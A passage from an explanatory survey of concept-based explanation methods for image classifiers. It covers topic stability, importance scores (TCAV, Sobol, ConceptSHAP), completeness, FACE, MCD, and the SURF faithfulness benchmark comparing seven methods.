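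TopK's topic similarity on DINOv2 was 0.542 in one study and 0.836 in the other. The studies differed in the number of topics and the training procedure, among other things, so an agreement score is hard to interpret without the settings that produced it. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) raise the same problem with the literature and compare seven methods under matched conditions.

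The paper's own method, ConSDL, removes the encoder. A standard autoencoder computes all the activations in a single step, which is fast but imprecise. In artificial data with about 3,000 known topics, a standard autoencoder found the topics almost perfectly, but its activations had a correlation of only 0.83 with the true ones. Keeping the same topics but solving for the best activations separately for each input raised the correlation to 0.98. ConSDL solves for the activations this way throughout training and also penalises near-duplicates among topics that are active together.

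Choi and colleagues tested ConSDL on two vision models, DINOv2 and CLIP, and two language models. Across 36 settings, average topic similarity between runs was 0.84, which was 1.9% higher than the best competing method. The correlation between activations was 0.78, which was 13.3% higher than the best competing method on that measure. On CLIP, roughly 9,000 of ConSDL's 12,000 or so topics had a close match in other runs, compared with 4,000 for a standard autoencoder. The standard autoencoder had one topic for beer bottles, while ConSDL had separate topics for bottle necks, bubbles and beer in a glass.

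High agreement can be misleading here too. Removing ConSDL's penalty on duplicates raised its topic similarity on CLIP from 0.78 to 0.85, but 5,564 of its topics were then near-copies of others. Agreement between seeds also doesn't mean that there is one correct set of topics. When Choi and colleagues enlarged the dictionary, six topics replaced a single "golden retriever" topic, including ones for fur, tails, muzzles and puppies. Which of these descriptions a reader sees therefore depends on the dictionary size the analyst chooses. ConSDL is also slower to train, and they tested it only on fairly small models.

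Topics that fail to recur may still be meaningful. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 autoencoders on the same layer of the language model GPT-2 and found that most topics recurred either in nearly every run or in almost none. The topics that rarely recurred had much less effect on reconstruction and on GPT-2's predictions than the stable ones. But as a group, they occupied a similar region of the embedding space in every run, which suggests that each run divided the same region differently. If the same is true of vision models, an explanation could sometimes report the combined activation of a group of topics more reliably than the activation of any single topic.

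Training many autoencoders takes a lot of compute, but it may not always be necessary. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that six statistics from a single run can predict which topics will recur. They ranked a stable topic above an unstable one 87% of the time. Stability also depended heavily on how many topics could be active at once. With a billion training tokens, about 64% of topics were stable when the limit was 64 and 56% when it was 128, but almost none were when it was 256.

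Finding the same topics in every run rules out one source of error. In the three-channel example, every exact non-negative factorization of the original patches into two topics gives [1, 0, 1] and [0, 1, 0], apart from order and scale. Runs that reach an exact solution will therefore all find the same topics and miss the only information the classifier uses.

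## Linking topics to the model's output

Fel and colleagues ran CRAFT on a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon, which ResNet50 had labelled "shovel". The two topics with the highest importance scores were dirt, which often appears in pictures of shovels, and ski pants, which people often wear to clear snow. This explanation of the error depends on the accuracy of those scores.

### Directional derivatives

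*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the first such score, TCAV. In TCAV, a person defines the topic by collecting examples, such as photos of striped objects. A linear classifier learns to separate the embeddings of these photos from those of random photos. The direction v, perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, represents "striped". ACE and ICE find their topics without labels but use the same score.

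If fᵢ gives the logit for class i, the sensitivity of image x to the topic is the directional derivative

Sᵢ(x) = ∇fᵢ(g(x)) · v

Sᵢ(x) is how steeply the logit rises as the embedding moves slightly in direction v. The TCAV score is the fraction of the class's images for which Sᵢ(x) is positive. A score of 0.9 for the concept "striped" and the class "zebra" means that a small step towards "striped" would raise the zebra logit in 90% of zebra photos.

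Because even a random set of photos yields a direction, Kim and colleagues repeat the training, typically 500 times with different random photos, and keep a topic only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. They also trained networks on captioned photos, some to rely on the caption and others on the picture. TCAV scores closely matched an independent estimate of which one each network used.

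TCAV assumes that the sign of a tiny change is a good guide to a topic's importance, so a topic that barely raises the logit in every image scores 1, while one that raises it greatly in 80% of images scores 0.8. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021), a paper on attacks against such tools, describes a variant that averages the sensitivities instead of using only their signs. If only a linear layer follows the split, the gradient is the same for every image, so the TCAV score can only be 0 or 1. Gradients at earlier layers vary between images, but Fel and colleagues argue that they get noisier with distance from the output.

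### Variance

CRAFT makes large changes instead of tiny ones. Using the approximation A ≈ ZD, it multiplies the topic activations in Z by random numbers between 0 and 1, rebuilds the embeddings and passes them through the rest of the network:

Y = f((Z ⊙ M) D)

Here M contains the random multipliers, and ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The importance of topic k is its total Sobol index:

Tₖ = E[ Var(Y | every multiplier except Mₖ) ] / Var(Y)

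The numerator is the average variance that remains when every multiplier except topic k's is fixed. It includes the topic's own effect and its interactions with other topics.

Suppose the rest of the network is linear and two topics contribute 2 and 1 to a logit. Each multiplier has a variance of 1/12, so the output's variance is (4 + 1)/12 and the indices are 0.8 and 0.2. The first topic contributes twice as much as the second, but its index is four times as high. Its index would still be 0.8 if it contributed −2, because variance doesn't depend on the sign of a contribution. The method also changes each topic independently, which can produce off-distribution embeddings, such as one with wheels but almost no bodywork.

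Fel and colleagues compared the Sobol and TCAV scores on more than 100,000 images by removing topics from the rebuilt embeddings, most important first. The logit fell faster with the Sobol ranking, and it also rose faster when they added topics in that order. This supports the Sobol index, although the test resembles how the index is calculated, since both scale down topics in a rebuilt embedding.

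*A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* points out that any attribution method can score topics if it treats them as the inputs. The choice of method matters much less when the topics come from the layer just before a linear last layer. There, a topic with activation zₖ and direction dₖ contributes exactly zₖ(dₖ · w) to the logit of a class with weight vector w. Multiplying the gradient by the activation, setting the activation to zero, and running Integrated Gradients from a zero baseline all give this number. The paper proves that these methods achieve the best possible scores on three faithfulness measures in that setting.

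### Completeness

An importance score ranks only the topics on a list, which may omit important ones, and TCAV does not detect such omissions. Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022) note in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* that several topics could be mildly related to a prediction while the critical one remains undiscovered.

In 2020, Yeh, Kim and colleagues, in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a way to measure whether a set of topics is sufficient. They divide an image into T overlapping patches, one for each cell of the model's feature grid. Let φ(xₜ) be the embedding of patch t and cⱼ the direction of topic j, both scaled to length 1. Their dot product measures how close the patch is to the topic. A low value shows only that the topic is absent, so the method sets any value below a threshold β to zero:

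vⱼ(xₜ) = φ(xₜ) · cⱼ if this is at least β, otherwise 0

It then scales each patch's vector of activations to length 1 and joins the vectors for all patches into one list, v(x). With m topics, the list has T × m numbers.

A learned map r (g in the paper's notation) converts these activations back into embeddings, and the model's own remaining layers, f, classify the result. In the experiments, r was a small neural network with 500 hidden units. Training changes r but not f, so the measure still depends on the model under study. The completeness of the topics is

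η = ( max over r of P[y = label from f(r(v(x)))] − a ) / ( P[y = label from f(g(x))] − a )

where y is the true label and a is the accuracy of random guessing. Suppose a model has 90% accuracy on 50 equally common classes, so guessing gives 2%. If the topics allow 79% accuracy, their completeness is 77/88, or 0.875. The comparison is with the true labels, so η measures recovered accuracy rather than agreement with the model. The rebuilt version could score 1 while making different mistakes.

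### Topics that matter only together

Yeh and colleagues use the XOR function to show why topics need to be assessed as a set. Suppose two topics each appear in half of all images, independently of each other, and the model outputs 1 when exactly one is present. For topic values c₁ and c₂ between 0 and 1, let the output be c₁ + c₂ − 2c₁c₂, so its slope with respect to topic 1 is 1 − 2c₂.

| Topic 1 | Topic 2 | Output | Slope with respect to topic 1 |
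|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

Someone who knows only whether topic 1 is present can't predict the model's output better than chance, so topic 1 has a completeness of 0. The same is true of topic 2. The two topics together determine the output, so their joint completeness is 1.

Yeh and colleagues divide this total with ConceptSHAP, which applies the Shapley value to completeness. For topic k, the score is

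sₖ = Σ [ (m − |S| − 1)! |S|! / m! ] × [ η(S ∪ {k}) − η(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S of the other topics, including the empty set. It is the topic's average gain in completeness over all the orders in which the topics could join the explanation. With two topics, both possible sets have a weight of 1/2. Adding topic 1 to the empty set gains 0, and adding it to topic 2 gains 1, so its score is ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = ½. Topic 2 also scores ½.

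TCAV misses both topics. In the two rows where the output is 1, the slope for topic 1 is positive once and negative once. This gives a score of 0.5, which counts as no effect in the significance test. The Sobol index would detect both topics, because changing one changes the output whether or not the other is present.

Another weakness of ConceptSHAP is that it cannot distinguish topics that are only sufficient together from topics that duplicate each other. If either of two topics is sufficient alone, the first one added gains 1 and the second gains 0, so each again scores ½ on average. Adding a duplicate of a topic would therefore halve that topic's importance, even though the model is unchanged. The number of sets also doubles with each additional topic, so exact calculation quickly becomes impractical.

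### Learning complete topics

Yeh and colleagues also use completeness to find the topics. They adjust the topic directions and the map r together to maximise

log P(y | f(r(v(x)))) + R(c)

The first term rewards topics from which the model's last layers can recover the correct label. The second, the regulariser, is intended to keep the topics interpretable:

R(c) = λ₁ Σₖ Σ_{x in Nₖ} φ(x) · cₖ / (mK) − λ₂ Σ_{j≠k} cⱼ · cₖ / (m(m − 1))

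Nₖ contains the K training patches nearest to topic k. The λ₁ term pulls each topic towards its nearest patches, so that a person can tell from these examples what the topic is. The λ₂ term pushes different topics apart.

The first term resembles a supervised topic model, which also has to predict a label for each document. In Yeh and colleagues' analogy, the patches determine the topic assignments z, which in turn determine the label:

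P(y | x) = Σ_z P(y | z) P(z | x) ≈ P(y | E[z | x])

The method uses the activations v(x) in place of the expected assignments E[z | x], and f(r(v(x))) in place of the prediction made from them. Replacing all the possible assignments with their average makes training much simpler but can introduce errors when a patch is ambiguous. The method doesn't need topic labels, but it uses class labels, unlike methods that only reconstruct embeddings.

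### Shapes and animals

To test whether the method finds the right topics, Yeh and colleagues made images containing up to 15 kinds of shape in random colours. Only five shapes affected the labels, through logical rules that combined them. A five-layer network learned the task with 99.9% accuracy, so it must have detected the relevant shapes. Each method then produced five topics. For each method, eight people looked at the ten patches nearest to each topic and chose the shape the patches had in common.

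| Method | Average number of correct topics, out of 5 | Automated alignment score |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness-aware method | 5.0 | 0.98 |
| PCA | 3.875 | 0.876 |
| k-means | 3.75 | 0.864 |
| ACE, using patches | 3.0 | 0.741 |

The result supports using predictions to guide topic discovery, but the test case was easy because each relevant topic was a distinct shape and the researchers knew how many to look for.

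They also applied the method to Inception-V3, an image classifier that recognised 50 kinds of animal with 90% accuracy. They asked for 70 topics, but the regulariser did not keep them all distinct, and removing near-duplicates left 53. Many topics were shared by several classes. One showed grass and was important for squirrels, rabbits and bobcats, while another showed an oval head with large dark eyes and was shared by rabbits, squirrels and weasels. The method achieved higher completeness than the alternatives, and removing the completeness term lowered its score considerably. In a small study, readers also found its topics easier to recognise than those from PCA or k-means.

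### Present but not used

High completeness shows that the topic activations contain enough information to recover the labels, but not that the model uses the topics. Suppose a camera system recognises ambulances by their blue lights, and its embeddings also record lettering, which the last layers do not use. If lettering and lights always occur together, the map r can learn to produce a "blue lights" embedding from a high lettering activation. The last layers will then output "ambulance", and lettering will have a completeness of 1, even though removing the lettering from the real embedding would not change the output.

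The map r is also open to Kumar and Ahuja's objection to complex surrogates. Explanations made from random topics should be less faithful, but they found that earlier surrogates failed this basic check. Completeness therefore needs an independent test. A low score is somewhat more informative than a high one, because it suggests that the topics have lost something, provided r is powerful enough and well trained.

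ConceptSHAP has the same limitation. Yeh and colleagues found four topics in a classifier of film reviews, with a completeness of 0.97, and added typical phrases from each topic to the reviews. Phrases from one negative topic reduced the average score from 0.516 to 0.103, while phrases from another reduced it only to 0.364. Yet the first topic had a lower ConceptSHAP score than the second, 0.280 compared with 0.306. Yeh and colleagues suggest that the second topic helps with weakly negative reviews that the first cannot explain. A topic's contribution to recovering labels is therefore not the same as its effect on the output.

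### Matching the model's predictions

Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025), in *FACE*, remove the learned map. Their method modifies non-negative matrix factorization so that the rebuilt embeddings, passed directly into the model's last layers, give nearly the same predictions as the originals. It minimises

½‖A − ZD‖² + λ KL( p ‖ q ), with Z ≥ 0 and D ≥ 0

where p contains the class probabilities from the original embeddings and q those from the rebuilt ones. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ p log(p/q), is zero when they are identical. By Pinsker's inequality, the sum of the absolute differences between p and q is at most √(2KL).

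To see what ordinary factorization loses, Bhusal and colleagues selected images that the classifier ResNet-34 had labelled correctly, then replaced their embeddings with reconstructions from 25 topics. With CRAFT's topics, accuracy on the class "train" fell to 40%. With FACE's topics, it stayed at 100% for every class they examined. The averages below show reconstruction error first, then KL divergence:

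| Image collection | ICE | CRAFT | FACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.296; 0.359 | 0.451; 0.240 | 0.497; 0.220 |
| COCO (everyday scenes) | 0.308; 0.596 | 0.457; 0.600 | 0.462; 0.458 |
| CelebA (faces) | 0.148; 0.212 | 0.498; 0.110 | 0.375; 0.021 |

ICE rebuilds the embeddings most accurately in all three collections, but FACE preserves the predictions best. FACE's advantage over CRAFT is large for faces and small for ImageNet. For ImageNet, Pinsker's inequality guarantees only that the probabilities differ by at most 0.66 on average, out of a possible 2.

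FACE minimises KL divergence directly, so its lead on that measure is unsurprising. Its results when topics are removed are stronger evidence of faithfulness. On ImageNet, FACE scored 0.891, CRAFT 0.752 and ICE 0.484 on a scale from 0 to 1, where a higher score means accuracy fell more steeply. For "grey hair", CRAFT's top topic was hair, while FACE's was facial features. Bhusal and colleagues take this as evidence that the classifier relied on the face, but they did not test how well people understand FACE's topics.

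The weight λ needs tuning because a small value improved the removal results, but very large values made them worse on ImageNet and COCO. The KL term also has an effect only when the images used for fitting show a difference in predictions. In the earlier three-channel example, two topics rebuilt the original patches perfectly, so both terms of FACE's objective would already be zero, and FACE would keep those topics even though they fail on the new patch.

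### Topics as subspaces

*Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* (Vielhaben, Blücher and Strodthoff, 2023) lets a topic span several directions. MCD writes each patch embedding as a combination of as few others as possible and groups embeddings that help to rebuild one another. PCA then finds the main directions in each group, which define the topic's subspace. One more subspace, perpendicular to all the topics, covers the rest of the embedding space.

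An embedding h then splits into one component for each topic, hₗ, and a remainder, h⊥. If only linear operations follow, the logit splits in the same way:

logit = b + Σₗ w · hₗ + w · h⊥

The contributions add up exactly to the logit, but they would do so even for random subspaces, because the remainder absorbs whatever the topics miss. A more useful number is MCD's own completeness score, which comes from the classifier's weights and needs no learned map:

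η = 1 − |w⊥|² / |w|²

Here w⊥ is the part of the weight vector that lies outside the topics. In the three-channel example, the weight vector [1, 0, −1] is perpendicular to both topics, so η is 0. Anyone who computed η would see the problem before trying a new patch.

On a version of ResNet50, MCD needed an average of 4.8 topics to reach a completeness of 0.5, compared with 146.7 single directions from PCA. The MCD explanation is shorter but not mathematically simpler, because each topic had about 44 dimensions and the topics together covered roughly 212 directions. MCD measures a topic's activation by the length of hₗ. Two patches can have hₗ vectors of equal length that point in different directions within the subspace, so one can raise the logit while the other lowers it. A map of where a topic is active is therefore an imperfect guide to where it supports the prediction.

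Training can also change how many topics an explanation needs. For the class "beach wagon", five topics gave a completeness of 0.89 on the original ResNet50 but only 0.49 on a network with the same architecture trained with a newer procedure.

MCD's topics can be hard to tell apart. *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* (Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues, 2025) replaces MCD's grid cells with regions from Segment Anything, a model that outlines objects and their parts. The method, HU-MCD, obtains an embedding for each region by masking the rest of the image inside the network's layers, which avoids most of the distortion caused by ACE's grey surroundings. It then groups and scores the regions as MCD does.

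In a study with 41 participants, people matched a highlighted region to the correct topic 70% of the time with HU-MCD, 43% with ACE and 31% with MCD, compared with 20% expected from guessing. HU-MCD also outperformed both methods when Grobrügge and colleagues removed or added topics in order of importance, although its lead over MCD was smaller when they added topics. Segment Anything learned from human-annotated outlines, which probably helps readers, but the classifier may not divide images the same way. HU-MCD and MCD calculate exact contributions only for layers followed by linear operations.

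### Recovered features with no effect

Even if a topic points in the right direction, it may not respond to the right input. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) tested this with a network small enough for its features to be known exactly. The network had to compress lists of 32 numbers, mostly zeros, into eight numbers and then rebuild them. It learned to represent 22 of the 32 input features and dropped the rest.

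Bal trained sparse autoencoders with 128 topics on the eight-number embeddings and matched each feature to the topic with the most similar direction, ignoring sign. By a common standard, a topic recovers a feature if their similarity is at least 0.90. Bal then presented each feature alone, set its matching topic to zero and measured the change in the network's output. If the topic was already at zero, this step could not change the output, and Bal called the match causally inert.

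In a deliberately poor autoencoder, 17 of the 22 matches (77%) were inert. Bal's abstract describes these 17 as features that passed the 0.90 standard, but in the detailed results only one of them did. The comparison is clearer in a second run with stricter control of the computation. The poor autoencoder recovered 18 features by the 0.90 standard, and three of them were inert. A good autoencoder recovered all 22, and two were inert despite similarities above 0.999.

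The good autoencoder's failures occurred because the network had stored some pairs of features in opposite directions along the same line, and the autoencoder used one topic for each pair. Since its activations cannot be negative, the topic responded to one feature and stayed at zero for the other. An explanation using that topic would always miss the second feature. Yet when Bal forced the topic to a negative value, the second feature appeared in the output, so a topic that cannot detect a feature can still be used to change it.

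Researchers can use a toy model to show that such failures happen and trace their cause, because they know its true features. They cannot use it to estimate how often the failures occur in a vision model, which has far more features and whose true features are unknown. Bal also ran the test on a published autoencoder for the language model GPT-2, using 83 concepts defined by example sentences and a lower similarity threshold of 0.5. Seven concepts passed, and one of those was inert.

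## Testing whether a topic explanation reproduces the output

An explanation's topics, activations and importance scores can each be wrong. One way to test all three together is to use a surrogate to compute an output from the explanation, then compare that output with the model's. The test's value depends largely on the surrogate, because a powerful one can match the model's output even when the explanation is bad.

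Kumar and Ahuja published the final version of their comparison in June 2026 at CVPR, a computer vision conference. They noted that each new topic method came with a new measure of faithfulness, and that nobody had compared the measures. Most of these measures delete topics and record how much the output degrades. Kumar and Ahuja distrust deletion, mainly because a model may respond unpredictably to what remains, so they focus on two earlier measures that use surrogates.

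### Surrogates that rebuild the embedding

The ICE surrogate rebuilds the embedding from the topic activations and passes it through the model's own last layer. Zhang and colleagues, who developed ICE, report the surrogate's relative error in the logit of the correct class, |yₜ − ŷₜ| / |yₜ|, where yₜ is the model's logit and ŷₜ is the surrogate's. They also report top-1 agreement, the share of images for which the surrogate and the model rank the same class first.

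ConceptSHAP's surrogate does the same with its learned map, and its score is completeness.

Neither calculation uses the importance scores. Suppose an explanation attributes the label "ambulance" mainly to the road surface and hardly at all to the blue lights. Swapping the two scores would correct the explanation but change neither surrogate's rating, even though readers rely on the scores to decide which topic mattered.

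Kumar and Ahuja set three requirements for a better measure. The surrogate should be as simple as possible, and it should use every part of the explanation, because an error in an unused part would not affect the measure. The measure should also count errors on all of the model's outputs, not just on the correct or predicted class. They judge that the ICE and ConceptSHAP measures fail all three requirements, although ICE adds no trained parameters.

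### SURF

Their alternative, Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF), copies the form of the model's last layer. Separating class i's weight vector wᵢ into its length and its direction, the logit for an embedding h is

yᵢ = bᵢ + |wᵢ| × (h · wᵢ/|wᵢ|)

This is already an explanation with one topic. The topic is the direction of wᵢ, its activation is the product in brackets, and its importance score is the length |wᵢ|. SURF keeps this form but inserts the topics and scores of whichever method is under test:

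ŷᵢ = bᵢ + Σₖ αᵢₖ zᵢₖ

Here zᵢₖ is the activation of class i's topic k, and αᵢₖ is its importance score. The surrogate needs no training, and a reader could compute the sum by hand.

SURF measures the error in two ways. For N test images and C classes,

logit error = (1/NC) Σₙ Σᵢ |yᵢ − ŷᵢ|

probability error = (1/2N) Σₙ Σᵢ |pᵢ − p̂ᵢ|

where p and p̂ are the probabilities that softmax computes from the model's logits and the surrogate's. The probability error is the amount of probability that would have to move between classes to turn one list into the other. It runs from 0, for identical lists, to 1, for lists that have no class in common.

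Each measure makes up for a weakness in the other. Logits have no fixed scale, so an error of 2 may be large for one model and small for another, and averaging over 101 classes dilutes an error on the predicted one. Probabilities have a fixed scale, but softmax emphasises the predicted class and can hide large errors on the rest. For a model that outputs a number, such as an age, SURF uses only the first measure.

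An example shows what SURF adds. Suppose an image has topic activations of 3 and 1. The model's true weights on these topics are (1, 2) for class A and (1, −1) for class B, so the logits are 3 + 2 = 5 and 3 − 1 = 2. Now suppose an explanation has the right topics and activations but swaps class A's two importance scores, giving (2, 1).

| | Topic 1's contribution to A | Topic 2's contribution to A | Logit of A | Logit of B | Probability of A |
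|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 3 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 0.953 |
| Explanation with swapped scores | 6 | 1 | 7 | 2 | 0.993 |

The topics still rebuild the embedding perfectly, so the ICE surrogate shows no error. Top-1 agreement would also miss the fault, even with more images, because A scores higher than B under both sets of scores whenever the activations are positive. But A's logit is off by 2, and the explanation exaggerates topic 1's lead over topic 2, giving 6 against 1 instead of 3 against 2. SURF gives a logit error of 1, the average of 2 and 0, and a probability error of 0.04.

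SURF can miss the fault on some images too. If both activations were 2, the true contributions to A would be 2 and 4, and the explanation would reverse them to 4 and 2. Because SURF compares totals and both pairs add up to 6, the error would be zero even though the explanation ranked the topics in the wrong order. Only a varied set of test images can expose errors that cancel out on some images.

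### Explanations of known quality

Nobody knows the true faithfulness of a realistic explanation, so Kumar and Ahuja tested the measures on artificial ones. They trained ResNet50 to sort Caltech-101 photographs into 101 classes and explained the model in three ways, each with one topic per class. The perfect explanation used the last layer's weights, as in the formula above. The partly random one kept those topics but used random importance scores between 0 and 1. The fully random one also had random topic directions. A sound measure should give the perfect explanation zero error and the fully random one the highest error.

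The table gives top-1 agreement first, then probability error, averaged over ten runs.

| Surrogate | Perfect explanation | Random scores | Random topics and scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptSHAP | 9.0%; 0.865 | 9.0%; 0.865 | 97.6%; 0.125 |
| ICE | 100%; 0 | 100%; 0 | 3.3%; 0.882 |
| SURF | 100%; 0 | 97.5%; 0.862 | 1.3%; 0.883 |

The ICE surrogate detected the random topics but not the random scores, which it never uses. ConceptSHAP's surrogate rated the fully random explanation far above the perfect one. Only SURF ranked the three explanations correctly. It was also the simplest, using about 200 arithmetic operations to get from activations to outputs, compared with 614,000 for ICE and 205 million for ConceptSHAP.

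ConceptSHAP's 97.6% top-1 agreement shows how a trained surrogate can mislead. Random directions still carry some information about the embedding, and the surrogate's million or so weights learned to pick the right class from it. Its logits were far off, with an average error of 168, but top-1 agreement does not measure logit error. When Kumar and Ahuja trained the same surrogate to match the logits instead, agreement was about 6% for all three explanations.

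The 9.0% for the perfect explanation is weaker evidence against ConceptSHAP because it probably reflects a failure of training. In this test, the surrogate computed each class's logit from a single number, the embedding's projection onto that class's weight direction. Multiplying that number by one suitable fixed vector would have reproduced every logit exactly. With 101 classes and 2,048 features, such a vector almost certainly exists, but training did not find it. According to their supplement, Kumar and Ahuja started with a learning rate of 0.1, 100 times the usual default for their optimiser, so better settings might have given a much better result.

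SURF was certain to give the perfect explanation a perfect score, because the explanation and the surrogate are the same formula. The check shows that SURF avoids two specific faults of the older measures, but not that it ranks realistic explanations correctly.

### A benchmark of seven methods

Kumar and Ahuja then used SURF to test ICE, CRAFT, ConceptSHAP, MCD, HU-MCD, a TopK sparse autoencoder and CDISCO, which finds topics by singular value decomposition and scores them with gradients. The three tasks were recognising the Caltech-101 objects with ResNet50, predicting attributes in photographs of faces with MobileNetV2, and estimating age from a face with a vision transformer. Each method learned its topics, usually five per output, from training images, and SURF scored the explanations on separate test images. The last row repeats the fully random explanation from the earlier check, which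 used the same object classifier but only one topic per class.

| Method | Objects: logit error | Objects: probability error | Objects: top-1 agreement | Faces: logit error | Faces: attribute accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDISCO | 3.40 | 0.932 | 0.2% | 6.77 | 50.7% |
| ICE | 3.33 | 0.628 | 98.9% | 5.55 | 76.1% |
| CRAFT | 3.19 | 0.878 | 90.6% | 6.87 | 19.6% |
| ConceptSHAP | 3.28 | 0.882 | 6.3% | 7.75 | 51.0% |
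| MCD | 2.60 | 0.426 | 99.4% | 2.83 | 96.6% |
| HU-MCD | 1.97 | 0.384 | 99.7% | – | – |
| Sparse autoencoder | 1.04 | 0.195 | 99.2% | 3.16 | 81.9% |
| Random topics and scores | 3.17 | 0.883 | 1.3% | – | – |

The sparse autoencoder did best on objects, but its probability error of 0.195 means that it put about a fifth of the probability on different classes than the model did. It can have this error and still reach 99.2% top-1 agreement. For example, if the model gives "ambulance" a probability of 0.9, and the surrogate gives it 0.7 and spreads the difference over other classes, they agree on the label but the probability error is 0.2. High agreement is also weak evidence of faithfulness because an explanation with random importance scores reached 97.5% in the earlier check.

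The importance scores of CDISCO, ICE, CRAFT and ConceptSHAP predicted logits less accurately than the fully random explanation, although ICE was clearly better than random on probabilities. The random explanation's logit error on the correct class was about 100%, the same error a surrogate would make by giving that class a logit near zero. The autoencoder's logit error was about two-thirds lower than the random explanation's, and its probability error was more than three-quarters lower.

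MCD did best on faces, where Kumar and Ahuja consider only MCD, ICE and the autoencoder clearly better than chance. CRAFT's accuracy of 19.6% is far below what coin tosses would achieve, probably because SURF multiplies CRAFT's activations by its Sobol indices. Neither is ever negative, so their product can never lower a logit, and the surrogate will tend to predict that every attribute is present.

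Only CDISCO and the autoencoder could handle the age task. ICE and CRAFT need non-negative features, which the transformer does not produce. ConceptSHAP works only for classification, and MCD is incompatible with the transformer. The predictions of CDISCO's surrogate differed from the model's by an average of 32.6 years, and those of the autoencoder's surrogate by 3.67 years.

A difference of 3.67 years is large compared with the model's average error of 5.14 years. The surrogate's average error in predicting a person's true age could be up to 8.8 years. *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) reports a similar problem with simple surrogates for networks that predict numbers. A surrogate could match a network closely and still lose the network's accuracy advantage over a simpler model. Some surrogates were less accurate than a linear model trained directly on the data.

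Results were mixed on two other object classifiers, InceptionV3 and VGG11. In Kumar and Ahuja's supplement, the autoencoder again had the lowest errors, with a probability error of 0.226 on InceptionV3 and 0.567 on VGG11. But on VGG11 its top-1 agreement was 62.4%, compared with 93.7% for ICE, even though its logit error was 0.47 and ICE's was 3.58. They suggest that these two classifiers spread their probabilities more subtly, so a small logit error can change the probabilities considerably. A ranking of methods on one classifier and one measure may therefore not hold for other classifiers or measures.

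### Why the errors are so large

Kumar and Ahuja give two reasons. First, most of the methods learn a class's topics only from images of that class, but SURF tests them on images of every class. To compute the "piano" logit for a picture of a crab, SURF has to describe the crab using piano topics, which fit it badly. The problem is worse for ICE and CRAFT because they use a non-linear procedure to find the activations. The autoencoder avoids the problem by learning a single set of 505 topics for all 101 classes, with five active at a time.

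The right error measure depends partly on what one wants from an explanation. In the logit error, 100 of the 101 terms for each image concern classes that the model did not predict. Someone who wants to know why the model predicted "ambulance" may not care whether the explanation gets the "piano" logit right, but they may well care about the "van" logit, because explaining why the model predicted "ambulance" rather than "van" requires both classes' logits. An error measured on the few highest-ranked classes would suit this purpose better than one measured on the correct class alone or on all 101.

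The other reason is that most importance scores were not designed to add up to a logit. ConceptSHAP's scores add up to an accuracy. Those of ICE, MCD and HU-MCD add up to the logit only when a residual is added, and nobody can interpret that residual, so an explanation cannot show it to a reader. For MCD, the SURF error in a logit is w · h⊥, the contribution from the part of the embedding outside the topics.

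Some methods may score badly on SURF because they use different units. CRAFT's Sobol index is a share of variance, so multiplying it by an activation doesn't give an amount of logit. CRAFT could therefore have found the right topics, ranked them correctly and still scored badly. This seems a fair objection to treating the benchmark as a test of the topics. It is a weaker defence of the whole explanation, because a reader given topics and shares of variance still cannot predict the model's output.

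An experiment in an earlier draft by Kumar and Ahuja helps to show whether errors come from a method's importance scores or from its topics. They kept each method's topics but replaced its scores with the ones that minimised the logit error. On a ResNet50 classifier, CRAFT's logit error fell from 3.18 to 0.67, so its original scores caused much of that error. But its probability error rose from 0.23 to 0.85, because the new scores fit the many unpredicted classes at the expense of the predicted one. They concluded that the topic a method finds for a class is not aligned with the class's weight vector. When they learned the topic directions as well as the scores, the logit error fell to 0.026 and the probability error to 0.005.

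The comparison with MCD may be unfair for a different reason. Kumar and Ahuja gave MCD five topics per class, like the other methods, but each MCD topic is a subspace that can span dozens of directions. According to their supplement, the surrogate uses a separate weight for every direction, while a reader normally sees one activation per topic. MCD's score therefore reflects a calculation that readers could not do, which goes against the requirement that the surrogate be simple.

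### The number of topics

Five topics per class is fewer than most of these methods use by default. ICE normally uses 10, and CRAFT and ACE use 25. More topics should make an explanation more complete, but people can hold only a few items in working memory, so a long list may be faithful but useless to them.

Kumar and Ahuja repeated the object test with increasing numbers of topics. CDISCO, CRAFT, ConceptSHAP and ICE either improved slightly or got worse on at least one of the two measures. The autoencoder improved at first, then fluctuated. Only MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily, and their gains soon levelled off, which suggests a natural point to stop adding topics. Using five topics therefore does not explain the poor scores of the first four methods. SURF's surrogate adds a term to the sum for each topic, so if a method's scores are on the wrong scale, more topics can add more error.

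HU-MCD beat MCD in removal tests, but on SURF it led only when both methods had few topics, as in a short explanation. MCD overtook it as the number of topics grew.

FACE was not in the benchmark. The KL divergences that Bhusal and colleagues report imply that its average probability error is at most 0.33 for ImageNet and 0.10 for faces. However, their calculation rebuilds the embedding, as ICE's does, and doesn't use the importance scores, so FACE's error under SURF could be much larger. FACE also uses Sobol indices, so the objection about units applies to it too.

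### How far the verdict reaches

Kumar and Ahuja conclude that no tested method is faithful to the model. Their formula has no threshold separating faithful from unfaithful explanations, so the result is better read as degrees of faithfulness. The autoencoder is moderately accurate on objects, and MCD and HU-MCD are less accurate. Readers cannot reconstruct the output from the importance scores of the other four methods.

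Even these grades depend on how the classifier was trained. In an earlier version of the paper, Kumar and Ahuja tested five of the methods on another ResNet50 classifier trained on the same photographs. MCD's probability error was 0.079 on that classifier, and they exempted MCD from the verdict. In the final version, the error was 0.426. The correlation between the surrogate's ranking of the 101 classes and the model's ranking was 0.808 in the earlier version and 0.145 in the final one.

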